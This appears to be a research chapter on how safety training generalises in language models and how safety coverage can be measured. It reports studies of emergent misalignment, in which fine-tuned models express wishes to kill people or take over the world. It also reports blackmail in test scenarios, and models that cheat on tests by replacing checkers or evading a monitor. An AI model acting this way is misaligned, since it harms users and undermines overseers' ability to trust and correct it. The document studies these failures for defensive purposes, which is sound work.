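Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) ran this test in *Before Retrieval Begins* on seven open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model had one tool, which fetched a web page. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none of which involved tools. They then gave the model 296 other harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page, and counted how often it fetched the page.

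The training clearly carried over to tool use in three models. The share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. All three still used the tool on at least 94.9 per cent of harmless requests. Subtracting these drops from the models' original rates suggests that they would still fetch the page for roughly 28, 30 and 51 per cent of harmful requests, respectively.

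The other four models gave no clear result. Two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and one made fewer harmful calls but also noticeably fewer harmless ones. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with a single set of settings, and describe the experiment as a pilot. Fetching a page is also much less serious than sending money or deleting a file. The results are still evidence against the view that refusals learned in chat never affect tool calls.

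A more direct approach is to do the safety training on agent tasks. *AgentAlign* (2025) reports that this improved safety for every model and category of harm it tested. Before training, for example, Ministral-8B-Instruct tried to carry out a request for unauthorised access to a database. Afterwards, it identified the request as malicious and suggested legitimate security practices instead.

Counting tool calls can be misleading about the result, whichever data developers use. Before the extra training in Nawal and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8 per cent of the harmful requests, by far the lowest rate of the seven models. But it gave harmful answers to a further 59.5 per cent from its own knowledge, without calling the tool.

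## When training spreads beyond its examples

In three of the models that Nawal and colleagues trained, learning to refuse requests in chat also reduced harmful tool calls, although no training example included a tool. Results like this are the best reason to doubt that safety training leaves large gaps. If a model relies on the same internal features for many kinds of harmful request, a modest training set may constrain its behavior on far more kinds than the set includes.

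### Why shared features spread an update

A small update on one input changes the output on another in proportion to how much their gradients overlap, and shared features make that overlap large. Suppose the last layer computes an unsafe-action score v · h(x), where v holds the layer's weights and h(x) lists how strongly each feature responds to the input x. The gradient with respect to v is h(x), so the overlap between two inputs' gradients is the inner product of their feature vectors.

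Let a chat request have the features (3, 1, 0) and a tool request the features (3, 0, 1). The first feature responds to harmful intent, the second to the chat format, and the third to the tool format. The chat request has an overlap of 10 with itself and 9 with the tool request, so training only on the chat request until its score falls by 4 also lowers the tool score by 3.6. If the shared feature responded at 0.5 instead of 3, the overlaps would be 1.25 and 0.25, and the tool score would fall by only 0.8.

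Large models seem to have such features. For example, Rodríguez and colleagues used a direction to separate harmful from harmless requests in both chat and tool use.

An update with very few trained weights can also affect many inputs if they share a feature. A rank-1 LoRA update adds (a · h) · b to a matrix's output, where h is the matrix's input and a and b are trained lists of numbers. It shifts the output along b, or in the opposite direction, on every input whose features line up with a. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the update has only 8,192 trained numbers.

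### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of broad spread is harmful. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code containing security flaws. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws or expressed a harmful intention. When the researchers asked the model about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes expressed a wish to kill people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. A control model trained on secure answers to the same requests did not behave this way.

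*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as roughly 20 per cent for GPT-4o, about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

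Training data other than insecure code can also trigger broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated correct and incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on any of the incorrect sets made it broadly misaligned, while training on the correct sets did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers.

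The effect of insecure code is less general than early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then used LoRA to train 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code, running each experiment twice. Only the two largest instruction-trained models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and three others did so in one. Bad medical advice affected all 12 models they trained on it. But their test questions concern harm and human safety, which reckless medical advice also gets wrong, so the medical result partly measures what the models were trained on.

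### Narrow updates with wide effects

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest update that would produce emergent misalignment. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, a single rank-1 LoRA update to one weight matrix was enough. Turner and Soligo's team also produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Some of their 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of their answers were coherent.

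Drake and Eberstadt then compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same insecure code, starting from the same Qwen2.5-32B weights. After low-rank LoRA, 3.4 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had the narrower effect even though it changed far more weights. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice had a broad effect, producing misaligned answers more than 20 per cent of the time.

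Their explanation is that the model already contains a malicious persona, and strengthening this persona makes insecure code more likely. A low-rank update has little room to learn the details of insecure code, so it uses the persona as a shortcut. Full fine-tuning has room to learn the narrow task directly. Bad medical advice is closer to the persona, so even full fine-tuning uses the persona to learn it. The experiments cover one family of models, and some were run only once. The full fine-tuning runs also used twice the learning rate of the standard LoRA runs.

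The two-weight model showed that training more weights need not give wider control, and this result is an example in a model of realistic size. Drake and Eberstadt did not test whether safety training works the same way. If it does, full fine-tuning might sometimes fit the safety examples more narrowly than LoRA would.

### Personas and shared circuits

The persona explanation comes from Wang and colleagues, who found evidence for it inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each with its own direction. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers, and tested each by adding its direction to the model's activations. Ten strongly controlled misalignment.

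The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call "toxic persona," responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The researchers suggest that the model learned such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers also strengthens the characters' many other habits.

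In 2026 Haseeb and Tahir asked whether different misaligned models also share the same machinery. For *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, they used LoRA to train three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, by how far each one pushed the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output and counted misaligned answers (in per cent):

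| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

If each top five had been chosen at random, the three would share about 0.001 heads on average. This figure makes the overlap seem more surprising than it is, because the three copies started from the same model and Haseeb and Tahir ranked the heads using the same sample answers. The replacement test is better evidence, though it used only nine questions. Between 11 and 23 per cent of answers were still misaligned afterwards, so other parts of the network must contribute.

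There are other explanations from 2026. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is a lower-loss solution than narrow misalignment, and Minegishi and colleagues find that the effect depends on how close the relevant features are to each other.

Misalignment appears late in training, which doesn't obviously fit the idea of a shortcut, since one would expect a model to take a shortcut early. When Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of models during training on insecure code, the models had on average learned 93 per cent of the task before misalignment became statistically significant. The persona may grow stronger for a while before it shows in the answers. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o was noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although the model's measured misalignment was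 still zero. Visible misalignment required 25 per cent bad answers for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

### Helpful spread

Good behaviour can spread as well. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps. Fewer than 150 examples repaired the model's answers on many other subjects.

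The repair was less complete than these rates suggest. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a different subject mainly suppresses the spread of misalignment without undoing what the model learned from the insecure code. Some other kinds of misbehaviour also had not returned to their starting levels after 180 steps. The model had behaved well before it was trained on insecure code, so the retraining may only have restored a disposition it still had. Teaching a new disposition could take many more examples.

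A later check found that such repairs can depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice, using LoRA of rank 1 and rank 32. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths of the two sets of answers, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. The GPT-4o result involved a different model and different data, so this doesn't overturn it, but it shows that a quick repair may have little to do with safety.

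The benefits of training can spread beyond its examples even when the model has not first been damaged. Training on conversations about other people's dilemmas reduced blackmail by Claude, and demonstrations in one subject unlocked password-locked models' skills in another. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Joshi and colleagues in which training on one set of facts could make a model more truthful about unrelated ones.

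### Alignment midtraining

A larger attempt to make training spread helpfully beyond its examples had disappointing results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports experiments with midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues had found that training on invented documents about well-behaved AIs made models choose better actions in multiple-choice tests. OpenAI's researchers tested whether this improvement would survive the later training of a reasoning model and carry over to realistic use.

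They took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and made three versions. One trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs act well, one on as many documents in which AIs act badly, and one on neither. All three then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents. The effect weakened as the tests moved away from the documents:

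| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions used to generate the documents | Good-AI version best, bad-AI version worst |
| Multiple-choice questions from a textbook on AI safety | Same order, smaller gap |
| Chat | No consistent difference between the good-AI and bad-AI versions |
| Tasks for agents | No significant difference in the average scores of the three versions |

The two versions scored differently on two of the chat tests. The good-AI version did better in a blackmail scenario, and the bad-AI version did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On every chat test, both did at least as well as the version trained without the documents. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may have made questions of alignment more prominent to the model. Outside the multiple-choice tests, additional reinforcement learning affected the scores more than the documents did.

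Anthropic had more success with a similar amount of text when it used documents about Claude's constitution. Those documents explained principles, and Anthropic then trained the models on chat, whereas OpenAI trained its models on reasoning tasks. Either difference could have affected the results. OpenAI presents its findings as early results for one kind of document and says that other mixtures, or an earlier start, might work better.

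### Controlling what spreads

Developers want some effects of training to spread and others not to, a goal known as selective generalisation. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a model that writes realistic but wrong medical advice to test students, but must still be truthful when it grades their answers.

The obvious method is to mix in examples of good behaviour, but a model can learn those examples as narrowly as any others. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model constrains the model more than one good answer per prompt does, because it discourages changes to the probabilities of all possible answers. But, as in GRPO, it only pulls the model towards the original model's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was safe.

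In *Objective Matters* (2026), Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues compared six training objectives on the same harmless data, using LoRA for all of them. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the models resisted jailbreaks about equally well. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, ordinary fine-tuning and DPO had made models endorse more statements typical of manipulative or callous personalities. A KL penalty prevented any significant change, and so did ORPO, which combines ordinary fine-tuning with a comparison between safe and unsafe answers. But ORPO reached only 60.0 per cent accuracy on a mathematics test, while another of the six methods reached 73.5.

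The evidence for the KL penalty is weaker on jailbreaks. Vennemeyer and colleagues say it limits the growth in vulnerability, but averaged over all amounts of mathematics training, attacks succeeded 11.5 per cent of the time with the penalty and 8.5 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning.

Inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, had the higher accuracy. The request can then account for the behaviour, so the loss puts less pressure on the model to behave badly in general. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with insecure code, this reduced misaligned answers from 4.75 per cent to zero. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that in earlier work the behaviour stayed latent and targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

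A more direct approach is to keep the update from moving the model along the persona direction, much as orthogonal gradient descent protects stored outputs. Drake and Eberstadt found that this also reduced misalignment from insecure code. But when they steered a model away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent. Steering in random directions did not raise it. They think the persona is only one part of what the model learns from such advice, so blocking it pushes training towards other harmful solutions. A developer who had tested the method only on code would have expected it to help with medical advice too.

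Stopping training early has a similar limitation. In five of the seven insecure-code runs that led to misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training before the misalignment appeared and still keep at least 90 per cent of the task learning. They never managed this with medical advice, where misalignment appeared after 39 per cent of the learning on average.

### What predicts spread

Similarity between the training inputs and later ones is the most natural predictor of how training spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang group that studied Fisher information) compared the activations that training prompts and test prompts produced before fine-tuning. The more directions the two sets of activations had in common, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them. The study used only LoRA and looked at one layer at a time, so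 the result may not hold for full fine-tuning.

Developers can measure both this similarity and gradient overlap before training, but only for inputs they already have. Similarity also has many dimensions. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. After training on forks with three and five tines, the network has a good chance of recognising one with four, a worse chance with six, and a poor chance with a two-tined wooden fork seen from below.

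The essay recommends training on more kinds of decisions in a wider range of contexts, but it reports no experiments of its own. Some evidence for widening the contexts comes from Claude's training, where adding unused tool definitions and more varied system prompts reduced misbehaviour in agent tests. Developers can see how varied a dataset is before training, but they usually need later tests to learn whether it varies in the ways that matter.

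Model size, the easiest predictor to look up, had a correlation of 0.67 with the severity of misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, which accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation. The correlation comes from 13 models, with a guess for the size of GPT-4o, and depends mostly on the few above 200 billion parameters. Turner, Soligo and colleagues obtained emergent misalignment in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, so any size threshold must depend on the data. A correlation with misalignment also doesn't establish that good behaviour spreads further in larger models.

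Shared features may be the best predictor, but most ways of using them require at least one training run. Zhang and colleagues partly predicted how well aligned a model's answers would be from the activations each question produced before fine-tuning. Their predictor explained 22 to 52 per cent of the variation, but they had to fit it to scores from models that had already been fine-tuned. Drake and Eberstadt measured how much the persona affected a model's loss after full fine-tuning. This measure correctly ranked four datasets by misalignment, though a random ranking would do so one time in 24.

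After training, a model's features can reveal a change that a standard test misses. Wang and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests. It scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a version trained not to cheat. On other tests, the cheating model was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

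## Defining coverage over inputs, behaviours and representations

A model can pass one test of misalignment and fail others, so anyone who claims that training has made it safe has to specify what that claim covers. Software testers have a similar problem. Test coverage is their term for the share of a program that their tests run, and a program with 100 per cent coverage by the simplest measure can still crash.

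### Running every line of a program

In this short program, p and q are conditions that may be true or false:

```
x = 1
if p: x = 0
if q: return 10/x
return x
```

A tester runs it twice, once with only p true and once with only q true. Together the two tests run every line, and each condition takes both of its values.

| p | q | Result | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | 0 | Yes |
| False | True | 10 | Yes |
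| False | False | 1 | No |
| True | True | Division by zero | No |

The program crashes when the second line sets x to 0 and the third line then divides by x. One test ran the second line and another ran the third, but no test ran both.

Updating every weight in a network gives even less assurance than running every line of a program in a test. The test at least shows what each line did in one run, but training can change a weight without the model ever attempting the unsafe behaviour that the weight helps to produce.

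Thirty yes-or-no conditions have more than a billion combinations, which is usually too many to test, so testers often settle for covering every combination of values within each small group of conditions, such as every pair. Covering all pairs would have caught the division by zero. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, cite evidence that nearly all failures in conventional software come from interactions between a few parameters.

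### Neuron coverage

A neural network runs much the same code on every input, so one test is enough for nearly full line coverage. In 2017 the developers of a testing tool called DeepXplore proposed counting neurons instead:

neuron coverage = neurons that exceed a threshold on at least one test / all neurons

High coverage scores were easy to get. Sekhon and Fleming cite experiments by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100 per cent of the neurons. In Sekhon and Fleming's own experiments, two inputs were enough for LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, yet they still found many more inputs on which similar networks disagreed.

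The score also depends heavily on the threshold. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, ran the standard test images through LeNet-1 and got 100 per cent coverage at a threshold of 0 but 23.8 per cent at 0.75. At a threshold of 0, test images activated every neuron in ResNet20, a larger image classifier, although the network classified only 68.7 per cent of the images correctly. Usman and colleagues point out that almost every test activates almost every neuron, and that differences in behaviour come from how strongly the neurons respond.

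Finer measures divide each neuron's range into sections or use groups of neurons. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, noticed that earlier evaluations of these measures had compared test sets of different sizes. A larger set covers more and finds more errors, so size alone can make the two rise together. When they compared sets of equal size on nine combinations of model and data, structural coverage generally did not track the share of inputs that exposed errors. A measure of how unusual the network's activations were, relative to those on its training data, did better, with at least a moderate correlation on more than half of the combinations.

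In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) criticise a leading coverage measure that uses the variance of neurons' activations. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. They argue that a coverage score should never fall when tests are added, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum so that testers can tell when to stop.

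Their first condition makes sense for test coverage, which describes how much testers have tried. Safety coverage is the share of the model's behaviour that training has constrained, so a new test that exposes a failure can rightly lower the estimate.

### Coverage over inputs

The most direct definition uses the deployment distribution, meaning the inputs that the model meets in use, with their frequencies. If D(x) is the frequency of input x, coverage over inputs is the probability that the model behaves acceptably on a randomly chosen use:

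C(inputs) = Σ D(x) · P(acceptable output on x)

One minus this number is the failure rate. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent could mean that the model fails once in a thousand attempts on every input, or that it always fails on one input in a thousand and never on the rest. Developers who need to distinguish these cases can also report the share of inputs on which the probability of an unsafe output is below some limit.

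To measure the failure rate, they sample inputs from real or simulated use, run the model and judge the outputs. Suppose they run 3,000 independent tests and find no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − f)^3000

If the failure rate were about 0.001, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests would be 5 per cent. After 3,000 clean tests, the developers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In general, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

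A rate of 0.1 per cent still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that limit to one failure would take about three million tests without a failure, for the same reason that a training run needs so many samples to include a rare act. Large services also get far more than a million uses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, would produce one harmful output a day on average.

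The limit of 0.1 per cent also assumes that the tests are independent and that the judge recognises failures. Testing 3,000 rewordings of the same 100 requests would provide much weaker evidence, and if the judge misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 0.2 per cent. Judges can also mark harmless answers as unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions, after which it answered many harmful requests with a single letter. An automated judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. The apparent effect of fine-tuning on safety also varied with the judge and the test questions.

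The main weakness is that the test inputs may not match real use. If 2 per cent of uses involve tools and all 3,000 tests are chats, finding no failures limits only the estimated failure rate in chats. The overall failure rate could still be as high as 2.1 per cent, and more chat tests would barely lower this limit. Real use also changes as users find new applications and attackers look for inputs that cause failures, so a good estimate can become outdated without any change to the weights.

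### Estimating rare failures

Developers can learn more from each test by estimating how likely the model is to fail it, instead of only recording whether it failed once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this likelihood the elicitation probability of a query. They found that many queries the model usually refuses have a small but non-zero elicitation probability, and that the highest probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries increases.

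Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Their method assumes that for large n

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. For example, if Q(100) is 1 in 10,000 and Q(1,000) is 1 in 1,000, the powers of ten are −4 and −3. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the power by three quarters, so the next two are −2.25 and about −1.69. The forecast is then that the worst query in 10,000 will succeed about 0.6 per cent of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2 per cent.

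Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72 per cent of those from a simpler statistical method. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions.

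The total risk can be high even if each query is unlikely to elicit a harmful output. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing harm, the chance of at least one harmful output is more than 99 per cent.

Measuring such small probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but taking only one sample can be very misleading. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the questions when it always chose its most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per question.

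They reduced the cost with importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations, sampled k answers from it, and corrected for how much more likely it was to produce them:

estimated risk = (1/k) · Σ h(y) · p(y) / q(y)

Here h(y) is 1 if answer y is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the original model's probability of writing y, and q(y) is the unsafe version's. Suppose the only harmful answer has a probability of 0.2 in the unsafe version and 0.00002 in the original. It should appear about 200 times in 1,000 samples from the unsafe version, and each appearance counts as 0.00002 / 0.2, or 0.0001. The estimate is 200 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 0.00002, which is correct. Ordinary sampling from the original model would need about 50,000 answers, on average, to produce the harmful one once. In their experiments, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10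 to 20 times fewer samples.

An accurate estimate for one wording may not apply to another. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the question 25 times without trying to break the safeguards, and on the worst rewording the chance was 28 per cent. They could still forecast the worst case among unseen rewordings from a random sample of other rewordings, but the test was fairly easy because both sets included rewordings of the same questions.

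The forecasts also need good initial estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score estimates of probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. A method that finds no failures may estimate the probability as zero, which would be an infinite error on a logarithmic scale. The proposed score stays finite and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

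All of these methods work from inputs that somebody has already sampled. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, so their forecasts would not cover a kind of request missing from the tests.

### Coverage over behaviours

Developers can partly compensate for an unrepresentative sample by listing what they want to constrain. They make a grid with a row for each capability, such as impersonating an organisation or deleting files, and a column for each context, such as chat, a mailbox tool or instructions hidden in a web page. Coverage over behaviours is then

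C(behaviours) = cells where tests show an unsafe rate below the limit / all cells

A rare context gets its own column here, even if it would hardly affect an average over all uses. The developers can give more weight to cells that matter more.

The number of tests needed increases quickly with the number of cells. A grid of four capabilities and five contexts has 20 cells, so running 3,000 tests in each would take 60,000 tests. Even then, if the true rate in every cell were exactly 0.1 per cent, about one cell in 20 would produce a clean result by chance. To have 95 per cent confidence in all 20 cells at once, the developers would need about 6,000 clean tests in each.

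Developers can also use the grid to check whether training generalises, by leaving some cells out of the safety training and testing them afterwards. If they leave out only fraudulent emails sent through a mailbox tool, training can still include fraudulent emails in chat and other harmful uses of the mailbox. The test then shows whether the model can combine two things it has learned to handle separately, like p and q in the short program. Leaving out the whole mailbox column is a harder test, and closer to what happens when a company trains a model only in chat and then connects it to tools.

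A grid fails if its list of behaviours is incomplete. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles. Each prompt contained a solution with a blank and the code that checked it, and the model had to return both with the blank filled in. It got a reward if its solution passed the check it returned, so it could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed. It could also remove the rule that it must use each number only once, or substitute an easier puzzle. Their monitor detected only the check that always passed. When they penalised what the monitor caught, that kind of cheating disappeared, but the model removed the rule in about 26 per cent of its answers. Ward and colleagues point out that a developer who relied on this monitor could wrongly conclude that the model no longer cheated.

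A list can also be too coarse. Suppose one cell covers all uses of a mailbox, and 10 per cent of them involve sending money. If the model makes harmful payments 5 per cent of the time and never fails otherwise, its average failure rate across the cell is only 0.5 per cent. Splitting the cell solves this but leaves fewer tests for each part. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used two existing sets of harmful requests, one with 440 requests in 44 categories (an average of 10 each) and the other with 700 in 14 (an average of 50). If a model passed every test in a typical category, that would show only that its failure rate there was at most 26 per cent in the first set and 6 per cent in the second.

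Adding more kinds of context soon makes it impractical to test every combination. Ten features of a request, such as its language, length and available tools, with four options each, have more than a million combinations but only 720 pairs of options. A few dozen well-chosen combinations can include every pair. Developers would still need to sample many outputs for each combination, because a language model's output is random. The evidence that most failures depend on only a few features comes from conventional software, and it may not hold for language models.

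### Coverage over representations

A third approach avoids having to list behaviours in advance by comparing what happens inside the network in safety training and in deployment. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Wang and colleagues used to find features in GPT-4o. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses these features to find gaps in training data. Its definition carries over to safety as follows:

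A(data) = features whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one input in the data

missing features = features in A(deployment) that are not in A(safety training)

If the mailbox assistant uses features for harmful intent, chat, urgency, tool calls and contact lists in deployment, and safety training activates only the first three, then training has covered 60 per cent of those features. Developers could look at the inputs that activate the tool-call and contact-list features and add similar inputs to the training data or the grid.

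This percentage measures exposure, which is closer to test coverage than to safety coverage. A feature for contact lists might be active in a thousand training examples that never give the model a chance to misuse one. To measure safety coverage, developers would have to test the model's conduct on inputs that activate each feature:

C(representations) = features in A(deployment) with an unsafe rate below the limit / features in A(deployment)

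Each input activates many features, so one test can count towards covering many of them, but Wang and colleagues' autoencoder for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features to cover.

High exposure can be as easy to reach as high neuron coverage. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) measured the share of features that became active at least once as prompts were added. For several autoencoders trained on a model's first layer, several thousand prompts activated more than 99 per cent of the features. Coverage was lower in deeper layers. The researchers also ignored features that fewer than 20 prompts had activated, because those prompts gave too little evidence of what the features responded to. Training can also activate two features separately without ever activating them together, just as tests can exercise two conditions in a program separately but never in combination.

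The features an autoencoder finds are not complete or unique, either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features always occur together in the data, an autoencoder cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if every tool call in its data had the user's permission, the autoencoder might learn a single feature for tool calls and permission. An unauthorised call could then activate that feature and look familiar.

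*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on three language models. It found that good scores on functional tests, such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations, do not guarantee that another training run will find the same features. Two reasonable autoencoders could therefore give different coverage percentages for the same model and data.

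### Training on perturbed activations

Developers can also use representations to extend training beyond the sampled inputs. In latent adversarial training, they deliberately disturb the model's internal activations and train it to behave well anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) divides the model into a first part f, which turns text into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into output. For examples x with good responses y, the training problem has the form

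minimise over θ: Σ max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with δ no longer than r

The inner step searches for a disturbance δ, of length at most r, that makes the good response as unlikely as possible. The outer step then updates the weights to make that response more likely despite the disturbance. In the targeted version, the inner step searches for a disturbance that brings out a particular bad behaviour. Mixing in ordinary training on harmless data, or penalising changes from the original model on such data, reduced side effects.

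This method can train against a dormant behaviour without its trigger. In the earlier three-weight network, the output was s · (p + v · z), with s = 2, p = 1 and v = 4. Without the trigger, z was 0, so the gradient for v was also 0. If the inner search moves z to 0.5, the output rises from 2 to 6. With a target of 2, the error is 4 and the gradient for v is 4 × 2 × 0.5 = 4, so training can reduce the triggered behaviour.

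The result covers only activations within a distance r of the training examples' activations. A real trigger may move them further than r, and the search can miss a bad direction within that distance. A larger r might include more triggers, but it also includes more activations that no real input would produce, and training the model to handle those could damage its normal behaviour.

### Using gradient overlap to choose examples

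Knowing that every weight changed is of little use for measuring safety, but information about which data moved the weights, and in which direction, can help. One way to use it is to compute the gradient overlap between the safety examples and inputs that call on a dangerous skill. Let f(t) be an unsafe-action score on a target input t, such as the log-probability of a harmful command that the developers have written out. By the first-order rule, one step on safety examples s changes this score by about

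Δf(t) ≈ −η · Σ K(t, s) · ℓ′(s)

A possible coverage measure is the share of target inputs on which this predicted change lowers the unsafe score by at least a stated amount. Averaging the overlaps would be less informative, because negative overlaps could cancel positive ones.

The earlier example with four inputs shows how this could guide the choice of training data. The weights start at (3, 1) and the learning rate is 0.5. Training on a = (1, 1) alone lowered the score on c = (1, 0), left b = (1, −1) unchanged and raised the score on d = (1, −2). The overlap between b and d is 3, which suggests adding d to the training batch. With both inputs in the batch, the gradient is (5, 2) and the weights move to (0.5, 0).

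| Input | Score before training | After training on a | After training on a and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| d | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |

When the batch includes d, the unsafe score decreases for all four inputs, including b and c, which training did not sample. Both versions update both weights.

This method is especially useful for acts too rare to sample. Developers can compute the gradient of a harmful command's probability even if the model would issue it only once in a million attempts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues that uses related information to identify the harmless-looking fine-tuning examples that most damage a model's safety.

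The calculation needs a lot of storage. One gradient for a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so 10,000 gradients would take up 140 terabytes. The limits of the first-order rule still apply, so developers have to test the model afterwards to find out whether the predicted change happened and was large enough.

### Gradient routing

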